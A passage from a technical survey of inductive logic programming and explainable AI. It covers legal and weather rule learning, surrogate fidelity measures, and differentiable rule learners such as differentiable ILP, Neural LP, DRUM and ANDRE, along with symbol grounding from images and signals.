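cause_illness(X, Y) :- cause(X, Y, Z), illness(Z).
injuries(X, Y)      :- cause_illness(X, Y), intent_to_harm(X, Y).
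```

The program concludes that Carlo is guilty of causing injury. An add-on then prints the proof as a tree of sentences, with each reason indented under the claim it supports. This took 0.078 seconds on average over 30 test cases. A different tool, which draws the proof as a graph, took 1.65 seconds.

The learned rules come from about 22 verdicts for each group of articles, or 70 for the largest group. One of them is:

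```
damage(R, V) :- slap(R, V), agent(R), agent(V), R != V.
```

Under the learned rule, anyone who slaps another person causes damage. In Italy, earlier verdicts do not become part of the legal code, so the program marks every conclusion that relies on a rule learned from them. A lawyer can therefore see whether a suggestion rests on the code or on an earlier verdict.

Several features of the law make a single proof impossible. The line between robbery and theft by snatching depends partly on how closely the object adhered to the victim's body, which nobody can define exactly. The program produces a separate scenario for each degree of adherence, and a user with a photograph of the handbag can rule some of them out. Courts also contradict each other. A court in Bari held in 2022 that neck pain is only pain, but Italy's highest court had classed it as an illness in 2008. Under one legal maxim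 the later ruling prevails, and under another the higher court's ruling does, so the program reports a contradiction.

The closed world assumption can change which offence the program derives. Under the encoded rule, violently snatching an object is snatch theft unless there was violence against the person, which makes it robbery. If there was such violence but nobody enters it, the program treats it as absent and derives snatch theft, and every step of its proof is correct.

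The program's rules produce its suggestions, so its proofs explain them. Judges reached their verdicts on their own, before ILASP fitted the rules, so the proofs don't explain the verdicts. Dovier and colleagues also want to use the program to clarify the logic behind a judge's decision. A proof could show that the verdict follows from the code and the facts entered, but the judge may have reasoned differently.

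It is also debatable how much ILASP learned. For theft and robbery, it chose from 11 candidate rules that people had written. For beatings and personal injury, it took 0.24 seconds with 21 hand-written candidates and 550 seconds when it generated its own 93,996. For some groups of articles, generating candidates would have exhausted the computer's memory. Dovier and colleagues report these running times but not ILASP's accuracy on verdicts it had not seen, so it is unclear whether the rules would match a judge's decision in a new case.

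### Explaining the symbols on a weather map

The study of Italian weather bulletins by Santi and colleagues includes such a test. Forecasters at the regional weather service look at the outputs of several deep learning models, which may disagree, and decide which cloud and rain symbols to put on the map. The researchers used 630 examples, covering nine places on the map on each of 70 days in 2025. They gave FastLAS2 facts about each day's cloud, humidity, temperature and wind as background, and it searched for rules that derive the forecasters' symbols. Each unexplained example added a penalty of 1,000 points. Using the temperature trend at the place itself added 1 point and using the trend at a neighbouring place added 2, which biased the search towards local reasons.

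One learned rule, with shorter predicate names, is:

```
sky(trieste, mostly_clear, summer) :-
    cloud_hours_below(trieste, 3),
    humidity_falls_in_afternoon(trieste),
    morning_wind(trieste, east).
```

One rule reads like something a forecaster might say. Another predicts light rain in Gorizia in winter when there are less than three hours of cloud and humidity is falling in Gorizia but rising in Trieste. So little cloud is a strange reason to expect rain, and the rule may just fit a few particular days.

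The test results suggest that this happened a lot. In each of five runs, the researchers trained on four fifths of the days and tested on the rest. Accuracy averaged 84% on the training days and 57% on the held-out days. Recall, the share of true cases that the rules find, dropped from 84% to 32%. Santi and colleagues consider the results promising because they mainly want to explain, not predict. But the rules can explain a symbol only if they derive it, and on the held-out days they usually didn't.

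The rules also use information that the forecasters did not have. The forecasters chose their symbols in advance, but the weather facts come from a later reconstruction of what the atmosphere most likely did each day. The researchers used the reconstruction because it is more reliable than simulated forecasts. Even a rule that always picked the right symbol would therefore describe only which weather goes with which symbol. An explanation of why a forecaster chose "mostly clear" would have to start from the predictions the forecaster saw.

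### Rules fitted to another model

Rules can be fitted to a neural network's decisions in the same way, as a surrogate for the network. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define an explanation as a simple, transparent model that closely approximates a black box over some region of its inputs. A global surrogate covers all inputs, and a local one covers only inputs similar to the case being explained. Their networks learn which recipes people prefer. ILASP approximates a network with weak constraints, which are rules that add a penalty to an option. The surrogate ranks the recipe with the lower total penalty higher, so a user can explain a choice by comparing the two recipes' penalties. The method needs only the network's outputs for sampled inputs, so it works without the original training data.

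This definition only asks for matching outputs, so it is open to Rudin's objection that the surrogate may reach them by a different calculation.

LIME-Aleph, the method in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, is an early example of a local surrogate. It uses LIME to find the most important patches of an image, then swaps pairs of them and has the network classify each altered image. If the network's score stays above a threshold, the image becomes a positive example for Aleph; otherwise, it becomes a negative one.

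The researchers tried this on a network trained to recognise images in which a green square is to the left of a blue one. For one image, the original and its swapped versions gave three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found a single rule that fits all seven, namely that a green square is to the left of a blue square.

That is the concept the researchers had in mind, but the network misclassified about 6.5% of the validation images. A rule that states the intended concept exactly disagrees with the network on all of those images, so it can't explain the network's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

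Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, argue for separate models on purpose, with a neural network to predict and logic to explain. Their networks classify molecules. Each input is the answer to a yes-or-no question written in logic, such as whether the molecule has a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. To explain a prediction, the method collects training molecules that differ from the new one in at most five of these answers. It then searches for a short rule that separates the neighbours as the network does. The score is

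$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{neighbours on which the rule and the network agree}}{\text{all neighbours}}$$

Average fidelity on seven datasets was high, from 0.87 to 0.99, but the neighbourhoods were tiny, averaging 3 to 19 molecules. The search also chose each rule for its agreement with those same neighbours, so the scores measure fit, not performance on new cases. On a dataset about cancer-causing chemicals, fidelity was 0.99 with about 3 neighbours and fell to 0.92 when the researchers allowed ten differences, which raised the number of neighbours to about 27. The network predicted poorly on that dataset, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect fidelity, because the rule only has to match the network's predictions, right or wrong.

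Several rules often tied for the top score, so the researchers chose between them using a chemist's ranking of predicates by relevance. The ranking affected between 24% and 82% of the explanations on six of the seven datasets. It probably made the explanations more sensible to a chemist. But because the ranking came from the chemist, not the network, it cannot show which of the tied rules is closer to the network's own calculation.

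### What 95% agreement can hide

An average fidelity score can also conceal where a surrogate fails. Imagine a hospital where a network reads 1,000 patient records and flags 50 patients as urgent. A surrogate made of readable rules flags 20:

| | Network flags | Network does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate flags | 10 | 10 |
| Surrogate does not flag | 40 | 940 |

The network and the surrogate agree on 950 of the 1,000 patients (10 that both flag as urgent and 940 that neither flags), so fidelity is 95%. But a doctor is most likely to ask about the 50 patients the network flagged, and the surrogate has no explanation for 40 of them because its rules classify them as not urgent. Its fidelity on flagged patients is 20%. An empty rule set, which never flags anyone, would also reach 95% overall.

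Anyone reporting fidelity should therefore break it down by outcome. The study of warehouse agents by Veronese and colleagues does this. The agents choose between moving forward, turning left, turning right and loading or unloading a shelf. Every logged step became an example for ILASP, in which the rules should derive the action the agent took and none of the other three. One resulting rule is to load if you carry nothing and a shelf due for delivery is zero cells away. For each action, the team computed

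$$\text{activation rate} = \frac{\text{times the agent took the action and the rules derived it}}{\text{times the agent took the action}}$$

The overall rate is low, but it varies widely between actions. The rate for loading rose strongly during training, while the rates for the three movements hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that loading is easier to capture because it has one clear purpose. Movements are interchangeable, since an agent can also turn right by turning left three times. They then applied the same rules to agents in a warehouse with 80 shelves instead of 32. The rates generally fell, though the rate for loading stayed fairly high. So an explanation of why an agent loaded a shelf deserves more trust than one of why it turned left.

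However, the activation rate does not penalize rules that apply too often. In the hospital example, the corresponding figure for flagged patients is 20%, but a surrogate that flagged everybody would score 100%. Similarly, a rule to load in every situation would get a perfect rate for loading. The training examples discourage such rules, but detecting one requires a second figure alongside the activation rate, the share of the times the rules derive an action that the agent takes it.

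Even 100% fidelity would only show agreement on the tested inputs, which is much weaker than the proofs of exact agreement that exist for some neural networks.

### Is a self-explanation always faithful?

When the rules are the predictor, there is no second model for the explanation to disagree with, so people call such explanations faithful by construction. That guarantee covers only the deduction, and an explanation usually contains more than the deduction.

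A proof doesn't show that its input facts are true. In Carlo's case, the program derives the offence from the fact that Carlo intended to harm Beatrice, which his lawyer would dispute. Whoever entered that fact had already decided the hardest question in the trial. The printed explanation makes this worse by opening with "It is evident that", a phrase from a developer's template that has no basis in the proof. By contrast, *HyDI*, which classifies molecules, uses the label "not verified" in its explanations for a condition that the proof does not check.

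A decision can have a valid proof even if the rule behind it doesn't state a cause. Suppose a factory trains an ILP system on photographs of its parts, and most of the defective ones happen to lie near the left edge of the picture. The system might learn that a part is defective if it lies near the left edge. It would then reject many parts correctly, with a valid proof each time, but it would also reject a sound part that was moved to the left.

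*An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (2022) describes a system that lets users correct such mistakes. It shows its classification of an image and the reasons for it, and the user can accept or reject each separately. If the user accepts the classification but rejects a reason, the system treats the case as "right for the wrong reasons", meaning that this reason should not lead to this classification. An inspector who knows that position has nothing to do with defects could reject the left-edge rule the first time it appeared, but someone without that knowledge would see a correct classification with a valid proof and have no reason to object.

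## How can a neural network learn logic rules?

The ILP systems described so far either put a rule in the rule set or leave it out. A neural network can't learn to make that choice directly, because it is usually trained by gradient descent, which works in small steps. At each step, a program calculates whether slightly increasing each of the network's weights would raise or lower its error, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The program repeats this thousands of times. It can't adjust the choice of rules in the same way, because a rule can't be slightly in a rule set.

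The solution resembles ASPAL, which attaches an on-off switch to every permitted rule. This method instead replaces each switch with a number between 0 and 1, and computes predictions with arithmetic that agrees with logic whenever all the numbers are exactly 0 or 1. The error then changes smoothly with the numbers, so gradient descent can search for the rules. After training, the method keeps the rules with large numbers and discards the rest.

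Take two candidate rules:

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

Give each rule a weight $w_i$, which can be any number, and turn the weights into shares that add up to 1 with a formula called softmax:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

If both weights start at 0, each rule has a share of 0.5. Only the lower rule derives the positive example `grandparent(clara, hugo)`, so the prediction for it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Only the upper rule derives the negative example `grandparent(adam, ben)`, which also gets 0.5. Raising the lower rule's weight improves both predictions. At a weight of 2, its share is 0.88, so the prediction rises to 0.88 for the positive example and falls to 0.12 for the negative one.

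### Differentiable ILP

In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) built differentiable ILP, a full ILP system based on this idea. Its rules are written in Datalog, a simple rule language without function symbols. A Datalog program cannot create new objects as it runs, so it always finishes.

The user supplies two templates for each predicate the system must define. Each template sets how many extra variables a rule may have and whether its body may use learned predicates. The user also lists any invented predicates the system may define. Every rule body has exactly two atoms, which may be identical, and no predicate takes more than two arguments.

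One of the paper's examples is the ancestor problem under other names. The first template allows no extra variable and no learned predicate, which leaves 8 candidate rules, including the rule that parents are ancestors. The second allows one extra variable and requires a learned predicate, which produces 58 candidates, including the recursive rule that a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor. Differentiable ILP gives a weight to each of the 8 × 58 = 464 pairs of rules and turns the weights into shares with softmax. Evans and Grefenstette first tried one weight per rule, which needs far less memory, but that version got stuck on harder tasks.

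To make predictions, the system gives every possible fact a value between 0 and 1. Background facts start at 1 and everything else at 0. It then applies all the rules at once, several times over. In each step:

1. For each rule, it multiplies the values of the two body atoms. If several people could stand for Z, it takes the highest product.
2. For each pair of rules, it takes the higher of the two results.
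3. It averages the results of all the pairs, weighted by their shares.
4. It combines this average $y$ with the fact's previous value $x$ to get $x + y - xy$, which never exceeds 1.

Suppose training has given the correct pair for `ancestor` a share of 0.9, and the other pairs derive nothing about Hugo. After one step, `ancestor(fay, hugo)` has the value 0.9. In the second step, the recursive rule multiplies `parent(clara, fay)`, which is 1, by `ancestor(fay, hugo)`, and multiplying the result by the share gives 0.81 for Clara. Adam reaches 0.73 in the third step and Iris 0.66 in the fourth. In ordinary logic, all four are equally Hugo's ancestors, and the soft version approaches that answer as the share approaches 1.

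Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an example with label $\lambda$ (1 if positive, 0 if negative) and prediction $p$ is

$$-\left[\lambda \log p + (1-\lambda)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Training therefore penalizes a confident wrong answer much more than an uncertain one. It changes only the weights of the rule pairs, so, unusually for a neural network, every weight has a meaning that a person can look up.

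Differentiable ILP solved all 20 of the small tasks that Evans and Grefenstette tried, while Metagol solved 17 and went into infinite loops on the other three. But differentiable ILP's success depends on its random starting weights. Over 200 runs per task, it always succeeded on 11 tasks and succeeded 96.5% of the time on `grandparent`, but learned to recognise multiples of three in only 10% of runs. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running it many times and keeping the result that fits the training data best.

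The main attraction was tolerance of mistakes in the examples. Evans and Grefenstette deliberately mislabelled some examples in six tasks. With 10% of the labels wrong, the mean squared test error was zero on four tasks and 0.005 on a fifth, but 0.065 on the sixth, learning who is whose son. With 20% wrong, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. By contrast, they say, a single wrong label ruins the result in traditional ILP. That is true of systems that must fit every example, such as Metagol, but not of Aleph or later versions of Popper.

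Memory is a more serious limit. With $|P|$ predicates and $|C|$ objects, there are about $|P| \times |C|^2$ possible facts. For rules with one extra variable, the largest part of the calculation stores about

$$3 \times |P| \times |C|^3 \times (\text{number of rule pairs})$$

numbers. For the ancestor problem with nine people that is about 2 million, which is easy. With 1,000 people it is about 2.8 trillion, or 11 terabytes at four bytes per number. Evans and Grefenstette therefore tested only problems with little data.

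### Rules as products of matrices

A knowledge graph is a set of facts that link pairs of objects by named relations. Knowledge graphs are often far too large for this method. One standard test set, drawn from the Freebase database, has 14,541 objects and 237 relations. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, which handles such graphs by learning only chains, rules that connect X to Y through a series of intermediate objects. The grandparent rule is a chain of two steps.

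Each relation becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every object. An entry is 1 if the relation holds between the row's object and the column's object, and 0 otherwise. For four members of the family, `mother` looks like this:

```
          Clara   Fay   Gus   Hugo
Clara       0      1     1     0
Fay         0      0     0     1
Gus         0      0     0     0
Hugo        0      0     0     0
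```

Multiplying this matrix by itself follows two mother links, one after the other. We get the entry for Clara and Hugo by multiplying the matching entries of Clara's row and Hugo's column and adding the results, which gives 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 1. The 1 × 1 term comes from the path through Fay.

Neural LP has to learn which relation to follow at each step. It follows all of them at once, each with its own weight. Let $M_k$ be the matrix of relation $k$ and $a_{t,k}$ its weight at step $t$. For chains of $T$ steps, the scores of all pairs of objects are the entries of

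$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{k} a_{t,k}\,M_k\right)$$

Suppose the weights are 0.7 for `mother` and 0.3 for `father` at the first step, and 0.6 and 0.4 at the second. The path from Clara to Hugo through Fay uses `mother` twice, so it scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If Gus adopts his nephew Hugo and the user adds `father(gus, hugo)`, there is a second path, from Clara to Gus by `mother` and from Gus to Hugo by `father`, which scores 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The total rises to 0.70, although Clara was already Hugo's grandparent. The scores are good for ranking possible answers, but they add up over paths, whereas in logic one proof is enough.

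With 237 relations, the product form needs only 3 × 237 = 711 weights for each relation it learns to predict, instead of one for each of the about 13.3 million possible three-step chains. A second neural network produces these weights one step at a time. It also learns how much to rely on the results after one step, two steps and so on, which allows chains of different lengths.

Yang and colleagues tested Neural LP on a graph of medical concepts called UMLS and a graph of kinship in an Aboriginal Australian community. They measured Hits@10, the share of test questions for which the right answer ranked in the top ten. With chains of up to two steps, Neural LP scored 92.0% on UMLS and 90.2% on the kinship graph. An earlier method, which alternated between changing the rules and adjusting their weights, scored 43.5% and 59.2%. Because Neural LP's rules don't refer to specific objects, they also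 apply to objects that were not in the training data.

### Why one product learns wrong rules

Multiplying weights has a side effect that Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, identified. Take two reasonable rules for `uncle`:

```
uncle(X, Y) :- brother(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
uncle(X, Y) :- husband(X, Z), aunt(Z, Y).
```

To learn both, the formula needs weight on `brother` and `husband` at the first step, and on `parent` and `aunt` at the second. But the product then also includes the combinations nobody wanted:

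```
uncle(X, Y) :- husband(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
uncle(X, Y) :- brother(X, Z), aunt(Z, Y).
```

The upper rule makes a man the uncle of his own wife's children. The lower rule has a similar problem, since a child's father may well be the brother of the child's aunt. If all the weights are 0.5, each of the four rules has a confidence of 0.25.

Choosing better weights does not help. If the weights are $p$ for `brother`, $q$ for `husband`, $r$ for `parent` and $s$ for `aunt`, the correct rules have confidences $pr$ and $qs$, and the wrong ones have $qr$ and $ps$. Both pairs have the same product, $pqrs$, so the wrong rules cannot both be weaker than the weaker correct rule. Sadeghian and colleagues generalize this to longer rules. For example, if two correct three-step rules have no atoms in common, at least two other rules will have confidences no lower than that of the weaker correct one. This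 especially harms explanation, because a wrong rule can rank high just by sharing an atom with a good one.

Their system, DRUM, adds up $L$ separate products, each with its own weights:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{k} a_{j,t,k}\,M_k\right)$$

In DRUM, one sub-model can put all its weight on `brother` and then `parent`, and another can put all its weight on `husband` and then `aunt`. The sub-models' weights don't mix, so the wrong combinations get zero. DRUM also includes a relation that links every object to itself, which can fill the unused steps in a short rule.

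DRUM can represent any set of chain rules exactly if it has one sub-model per rule. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may still find different ones. In the experiments, DRUM did better with four sub-models than with one, by more than seven percent on some measures for UMLS.

### Longer rules that branch

DRUM still learns only chains. Yet many useful conditions branch, as in this rule about objects in a picture:

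```
person(X) :- inside(X, Y), car(Y), on(Z, X), clothing(Z).
```

The rule starts from X and goes in two directions, to the car and to the clothing. Yang and Song (2019), in *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning*, wanted rules of this kind because their stated aim was "interpretable and self-explanatory decisions". They also criticise Neural LP because its rules can change from one query to the next, and a good explanation should hold across the whole dataset. (In Yang and colleagues' description, the network that sets the weights receives only the relation in question, not the object, so this criticism may not be fair.)

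Neural Logic Inductive Learning splits the search into three levels, each with adjustable weights. The lowest level finds paths, such as the one from X to whatever X is inside. The middle level turns paths into statements, such as "X is inside a car". The top level combines statements with "and" and "not". Because each layer of combinations can join the results of the layer below, training time grows with the logarithm of the rule's length, whereas Neural LP's grows in proportion to the length. Neural Logic Inductive Learning searched for rules of length 32 in about the time Neural LP needed for length 3.

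It was also faster on standard tests, taking 82 minutes instead of 250 on a Freebase graph and 12 instead of 54 on a graph of word meanings. Its accuracy was about the same. On Freebase, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank) rose from 0.24 to 0.25, but Hits@10 fell from 36.2% to 32.4%. Yang and Song explain that short chains already capture most of the useful patterns in these graphs, so being able to find longer rules helps little.

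### Learning without templates

In *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022) eliminated the templates used in differentiable ILP. To do so, they first turned the facts into a table. Each row assigns people to X, Y and Z. The columns record which possible conditions are true for those people, and a final column records whether the target fact is true. If X is Clara, Y is Hugo and Z is Fay, the condition columns for `parent(X, Z)` and `parent(Z, Y)` and the final column for `grandparent(X, Y)` all contain 1.

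A rule is then a list of weights, one per column, that add up to 1. The grandparent rule gives each of its two conditions a weight of 0.5. It fires when the weights of the true conditions add up to 1, so both conditions must be true. During training, a smooth curve replaces this sharp threshold. The drawback is the size of the table. With three variables, nine people give up to 9³ = 729 rows, and 1,000 people give up to a billion.

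*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) uses the same kind of table. For each possible condition in each rule, it learns three probabilities, for including the condition, including its negation and leaving it out. A condition left out counts as 1, which has no effect on an "and".

ANDRE's main novelty is its arithmetic for "and" and "or". Earlier systems mostly multiply, which works for 0s and 1s but not for uncertain values. Ten conditions that each have the value 0.9 multiply to 0.35, so a rule whose conditions are all probably true looks probably false. ANDRE approximates the minimum instead, with a weighted average that favours small values. For conditions with values $B_1, \dots, B_m$, it computes

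$$\frac{\sum_j e^{-\beta B_j} B_j}{\sum_j e^{-\beta B_j}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. Ten values of 0.9 now give 0.9. With $\beta = 10$, the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.201. "Or" works the same way without the minus signs, which favours large values. Extra terms in the loss push each rule to mention both X and Y and to use any additional variable at least twice. Given `father` and `mother`, ANDRE learns all four grandparent rules.

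It found fully accurate rules on all ten classic ILP tasks in the comparison, as did DFORL, a successor to Gao and colleagues' system. On UMLS, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.772, against 0.750 for DFORL and 0.667 for Neural LP. The older systems' results should be read with some caution, because some are lower than first reported, presumably owing to different set-ups. Neural LP's Hits@10 on UMLS is 72.3% here, but Yang and colleagues reported up to 93.2%. Differentiable ILP scores zero here on learning even numbers, but Evans and Grefenstette reported that it succeeded in every run of one version of the task.

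The clearest evidence for the new arithmetic comes from synthetic data with uncertain values, where replacing it with multiplication cut ANDRE's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.76. When the researchers also flipped some of the labels, ANDRE's average accuracy for three target rule sets was between 0.71 and 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for DFORL. ANDRE recovered 9 of the 14 true rules in these noisy tests, well ahead of DFORL, but its output still lacked about a third of the rules.

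### One network for many tasks

All these networks are trained from scratch on every new problem. In *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, Phua (2026) instead trains one network, the Neural Rule Inducer, on about 4 million small artificial problems and then applies it to real data without retraining. Each artificial problem has a random formula with 6 to 12 yes-or-no variables, and 24 to 48 examples labelled by that formula.

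The Neural Rule Inducer can transfer what it learned because it never uses the variables' names. It describes each condition by 18 statistics, such as how often the condition is true among positive and negative examples. A condition that is common among the positives and rare among the negatives probably belongs in a rule, whether it is about blood sugar or chess. The network also uses the individual examples, since two conditions can have the same statistics but cover different cases. It then fills eight slots in parallel, each with room for one rule. Every slot has a gate between 0 and 1, and the system keeps the rules whose gates are at least 0.5.

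Phua tested it on 14 public datasets, using a fifth of each to produce the rules and the rest to test them. It averaged 69.7%, while the best competitor, which trains separately on each dataset, averaged 82.7%. Its results ranged from 88.3% on breast cancer and US congressional votes to 51.2% on car evaluations. On diabetes it scored 68.0%, beating all eight competitors, with the rule that a patient has diabetes if both glucose and age are above the median. Twelve of the datasets have more variables than the network saw in training, so for those it has to add untrained random weights to one of its auxiliary parts.

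It tolerates wrong labels well. With 30% of the labels flipped, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.4%, while the accuracy of RIPPER, a classic rule learner, fell from 98.4% to 70.3%.

The most telling experiment for explanation tested whether the network found the formula that produced the labels. It did so 99.5% of the time when the formula was a single condition, but only 24.0% of the time when it consisted of four rules with three conditions each. Prediction accuracy stayed between 85% and 100% throughout, so high accuracy is not reliable evidence that the network found the right rules.

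The Neural Rule Inducer also can't learn `grandparent`. Its rules combine yes-or-no properties of a single case, such as one patient, and have no variables to link one person to another. Phua leaves relations to future work.

### Reading the rules off the weights

Training rarely ends with weights of exactly 0 and 1, so somebody has to decide which rules count as learned. In the Neural LP example, the weights 0.7 and 0.3 at the first step and 0.6 and 0.4 at the second give these confidences:

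| Rule for a grandparent | Confidence |
|---|---|
| mother's mother | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| father's mother | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| mother's father | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| father's father | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

All four rules are correct. A threshold of 0.1 keeps them all, but a threshold of 0.15 drops the last one. The extracted rules then no longer imply that Adam is a grandparent of Dora, although the network still gives that pair a score of 0.12. Keeping only the strongest rule would drop the other three.

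Differentiable ILP keeps every candidate whose share of the weight is above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette say they chose arbitrarily. The threshold hardly matters on error-free data, because successful runs end with all the weight on one candidate. Mislabelled examples tend to spread the weight out. With 464 candidate pairs, every pair could fall below 0.1, and the program would extract nothing. Sharifi and colleagues likewise warn that ANDRE's rules can depend on the threshold in borderline cases.

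Yang and Song avoid part of the problem by averaging over many possible rules only during training. For testing, they keep only the largest weight in each set, so the accuracy they report is that of the explicit rules, not the soft network.

Neural LP instead keeps the whole weighted mixture, which Yang and colleagues treat as a set of rules with different confidences. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so with 237 relations at least 56,169 two-step rules contribute to the scores. The top few rules are only the largest terms in that sum, and the many small terms together can change which answer ranks first. To find out whether they do, someone has to compare the extracted rules with the network's predictions.

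## Can logic rules explain decisions about images and other raw data?

In most of the examples so far, somebody typed in the facts. The user wrote that Fay is Hugo's mother, and the learner started from there. A photograph contains no such facts, only numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Suppose a camera watches a road, and an ILP system has learned this rule for its pictures:

```
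danger(S) :- vehicle(S, V), crossing(S, C), near(V, C).
```

A logic rule might classify a scene as dangerous if it contains a vehicle near a crossing. The rule is easy to read, but it explains a decision about a picture only if some method reliably determines which pixels show a vehicle and what distance counts as near. Researchers use the term "symbol grounding" for this problem of linking symbols to raw inputs.

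### From pixels to facts

Usually, a neural network turns the picture into facts, and a rule learner then learns from those facts as if a user had typed them. Many ILP papers study only the rule learner. In their block-stacking experiment, for example, Borys and Stepanova assume that the function that turns each demonstration into facts is given. Rader and Russo found that systems combining neural networks with answer set programming often beat purely neural ones, but mostly on datasets with simple inputs unlike real-world data.

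Now imagine a picture in which a delivery van is 60 metres from a crossing and a poster of a car hangs right beside the crossing. The network mistakes the poster for a vehicle and produces these facts, where `v1` is the van and `v2` is the poster:

```
vehicle(s1, v1).   vehicle(s1, v2).   crossing(s1, c1).   near(v2, c1).
```

The rule derives `danger(s1)`, and a template turns the proof into "Danger, because there is a vehicle near the crossing." The rule is sensible and the proof is valid, but the system would still report danger if the van drove away. Someone looking at the picture will see the van, assume the sentence is about it, and may conclude that the system is very cautious about distance.

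Small error rates add up. Suppose the network is right about vehicles 95% of the time, about crossings 98% and about nearness 90%, and its errors are independent. All three facts are then right about 84% of the time (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90), so about one explanation in six contains a false fact, even if the rule is never wrong.

One remedy is to measure the detectors' errors and take them into account. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, do this with rules that experts wrote for identifying bees. A green metallic sweat bee, for example, has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. Their system, FLUENT, scores each rule using the detectors' error rates and how common each feature is. The road camera shows why both matter. If 10% of scenes contain a vehicle,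 and the detector finds 95% of those but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the others, the chance that a reported vehicle is real is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 0.68$$

FLUENT also shows where it found each feature. It covers the picture one patch at a time and highlights the patch that lowers the detector's score most when covered. In the road example, a highlight on the poster would expose the mistake. However, Mirhaji and colleagues point out that the chosen rule does not reconstruct how the image classifier reached its decision, so it isn't a self-explanation.

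### What counts as near

Nearness is a matter of degree, so somebody or something has to draw the line. Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, a company white paper, compared two ways of doing so on a public set of videos. The rule learner had to define when two people are meeting. In one version, the predicate `close` used a distance set by hand. In the other, a neural network learned `close` without any examples labelled as close or not close. Its only feedback was whether the rules gave the right answer about meetings. The search found the same two rules both times (P is a pair of people and T is a moment):

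```
meeting(P, T) :- both_active(P, T), close(P, T).
meeting(P, T) :- both_inactive(P, T), close(P, T).
```

The researchers report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The average F1 was 0.79 with the hand-set distance and 0.83 with the learned detector. All of the difference comes from one of the three test splits.

The learned detector did far worse in a different search, for rules about when a meeting begins. Its F1 was 0.001, compared with 0.73 for the hand-set distance. In nine of the ten runs, the search rejected the rule that used the detector. In the tenth, the rule picked out only pairs who really were close, but it found just 27% of them. Dubrovin and colleagues attribute the poor result to the search, which had only a handful of meeting starts to learn from and required a rule to cover several of them. Either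 way, the learned `close` was much narrower than the ordinary word, and nobody could have found this out by reading the rule.

The better results also call for some caution because the video set contains duplicates. When the researchers put each group of related scenes entirely in either the training set or the test set, the rules for detecting meetings scored zero.

### Learning symbols without labels

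Most two-stage systems use a network that has already learned the relevant symbols from labelled examples. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, call this explicit label leakage. For example, differentiable ILP can learn from images only after a separate pre-trained network has turned them into symbols. This is fine if the labels exist, but it doesn't show whether the system could have found useful symbols by itself. Often nobody has labelled the features that matter, such as a particular dip in a heart trace.

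Their system, NeurRL, needs a label only for each whole recording. It works as follows:

1. It cuts each recording into short overlapping pieces, usually two to five measurements long.
2. A neural network compresses each piece into a short code, and a clustering method sorts similar codes into five groups. Each group becomes a predicate, such as `pattern_2`.
3. It divides the recording into about ten regions, which also become predicates.
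4. A differentiable rule learner finds which patterns in which regions indicate the class.

Training minimises the sum of three errors, which measure how badly the codes reproduce the pieces, how far the codes lie from the centres of their groups, and how badly the rule network predicts the class. The groups can therefore shift to suit the rules. One rule for heart traces is:

```
positive :- pattern_2(X), region_1(X), pattern_1(Y), region_2(Y).
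```

According to the researchers, this means the signal falls between time points 15 and 25 and rises between 30 and 40. The rule was right in 83% of the cases it applied to and covered 89% of all positive cases.

On 13 standard datasets of recordings, the rules averaged 84.2% accuracy. SSSL, an earlier method that looks for characteristic shapes, averaged 85.9%, and NeurRL's own network, from which the rules were extracted, averaged 89.1%. The gap between the rules and SSSL varied a lot, with the rules scoring 96.4% to SSSL's 79.2% on one dataset and 68.9% to SSSL's 81.3% on another. The rules' scores may be too high, because Gao and colleagues used the test data to decide which rules were precise enough to keep.

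NeurRL was also tried on handwritten digits, with each image laid out as a single row of pixels. Its rule for telling a 1 from a 0 is that certain small areas of the image are all black. The rule separates these two digits but doesn't describe what a 1 looks like, and it makes sense only next to a picture with those areas highlighted.

NeurRL avoids label leakage, but somebody still has to name the symbols afterwards. `pattern_2` means only that a piece belongs to group 2. People chose the word "falls" after looking at highlighted examples, and some pieces in the group may not fall.

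*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents γILP, a follow-up system designed to learn relations between objects in images. γILP learned complete rules for odd numbers, even numbers and "less than" from pictures of digits, without labels identifying the digits. Its rules for multiples of three and five were correct but incomplete, because complete rules need more variables than it could handle in the time allowed.

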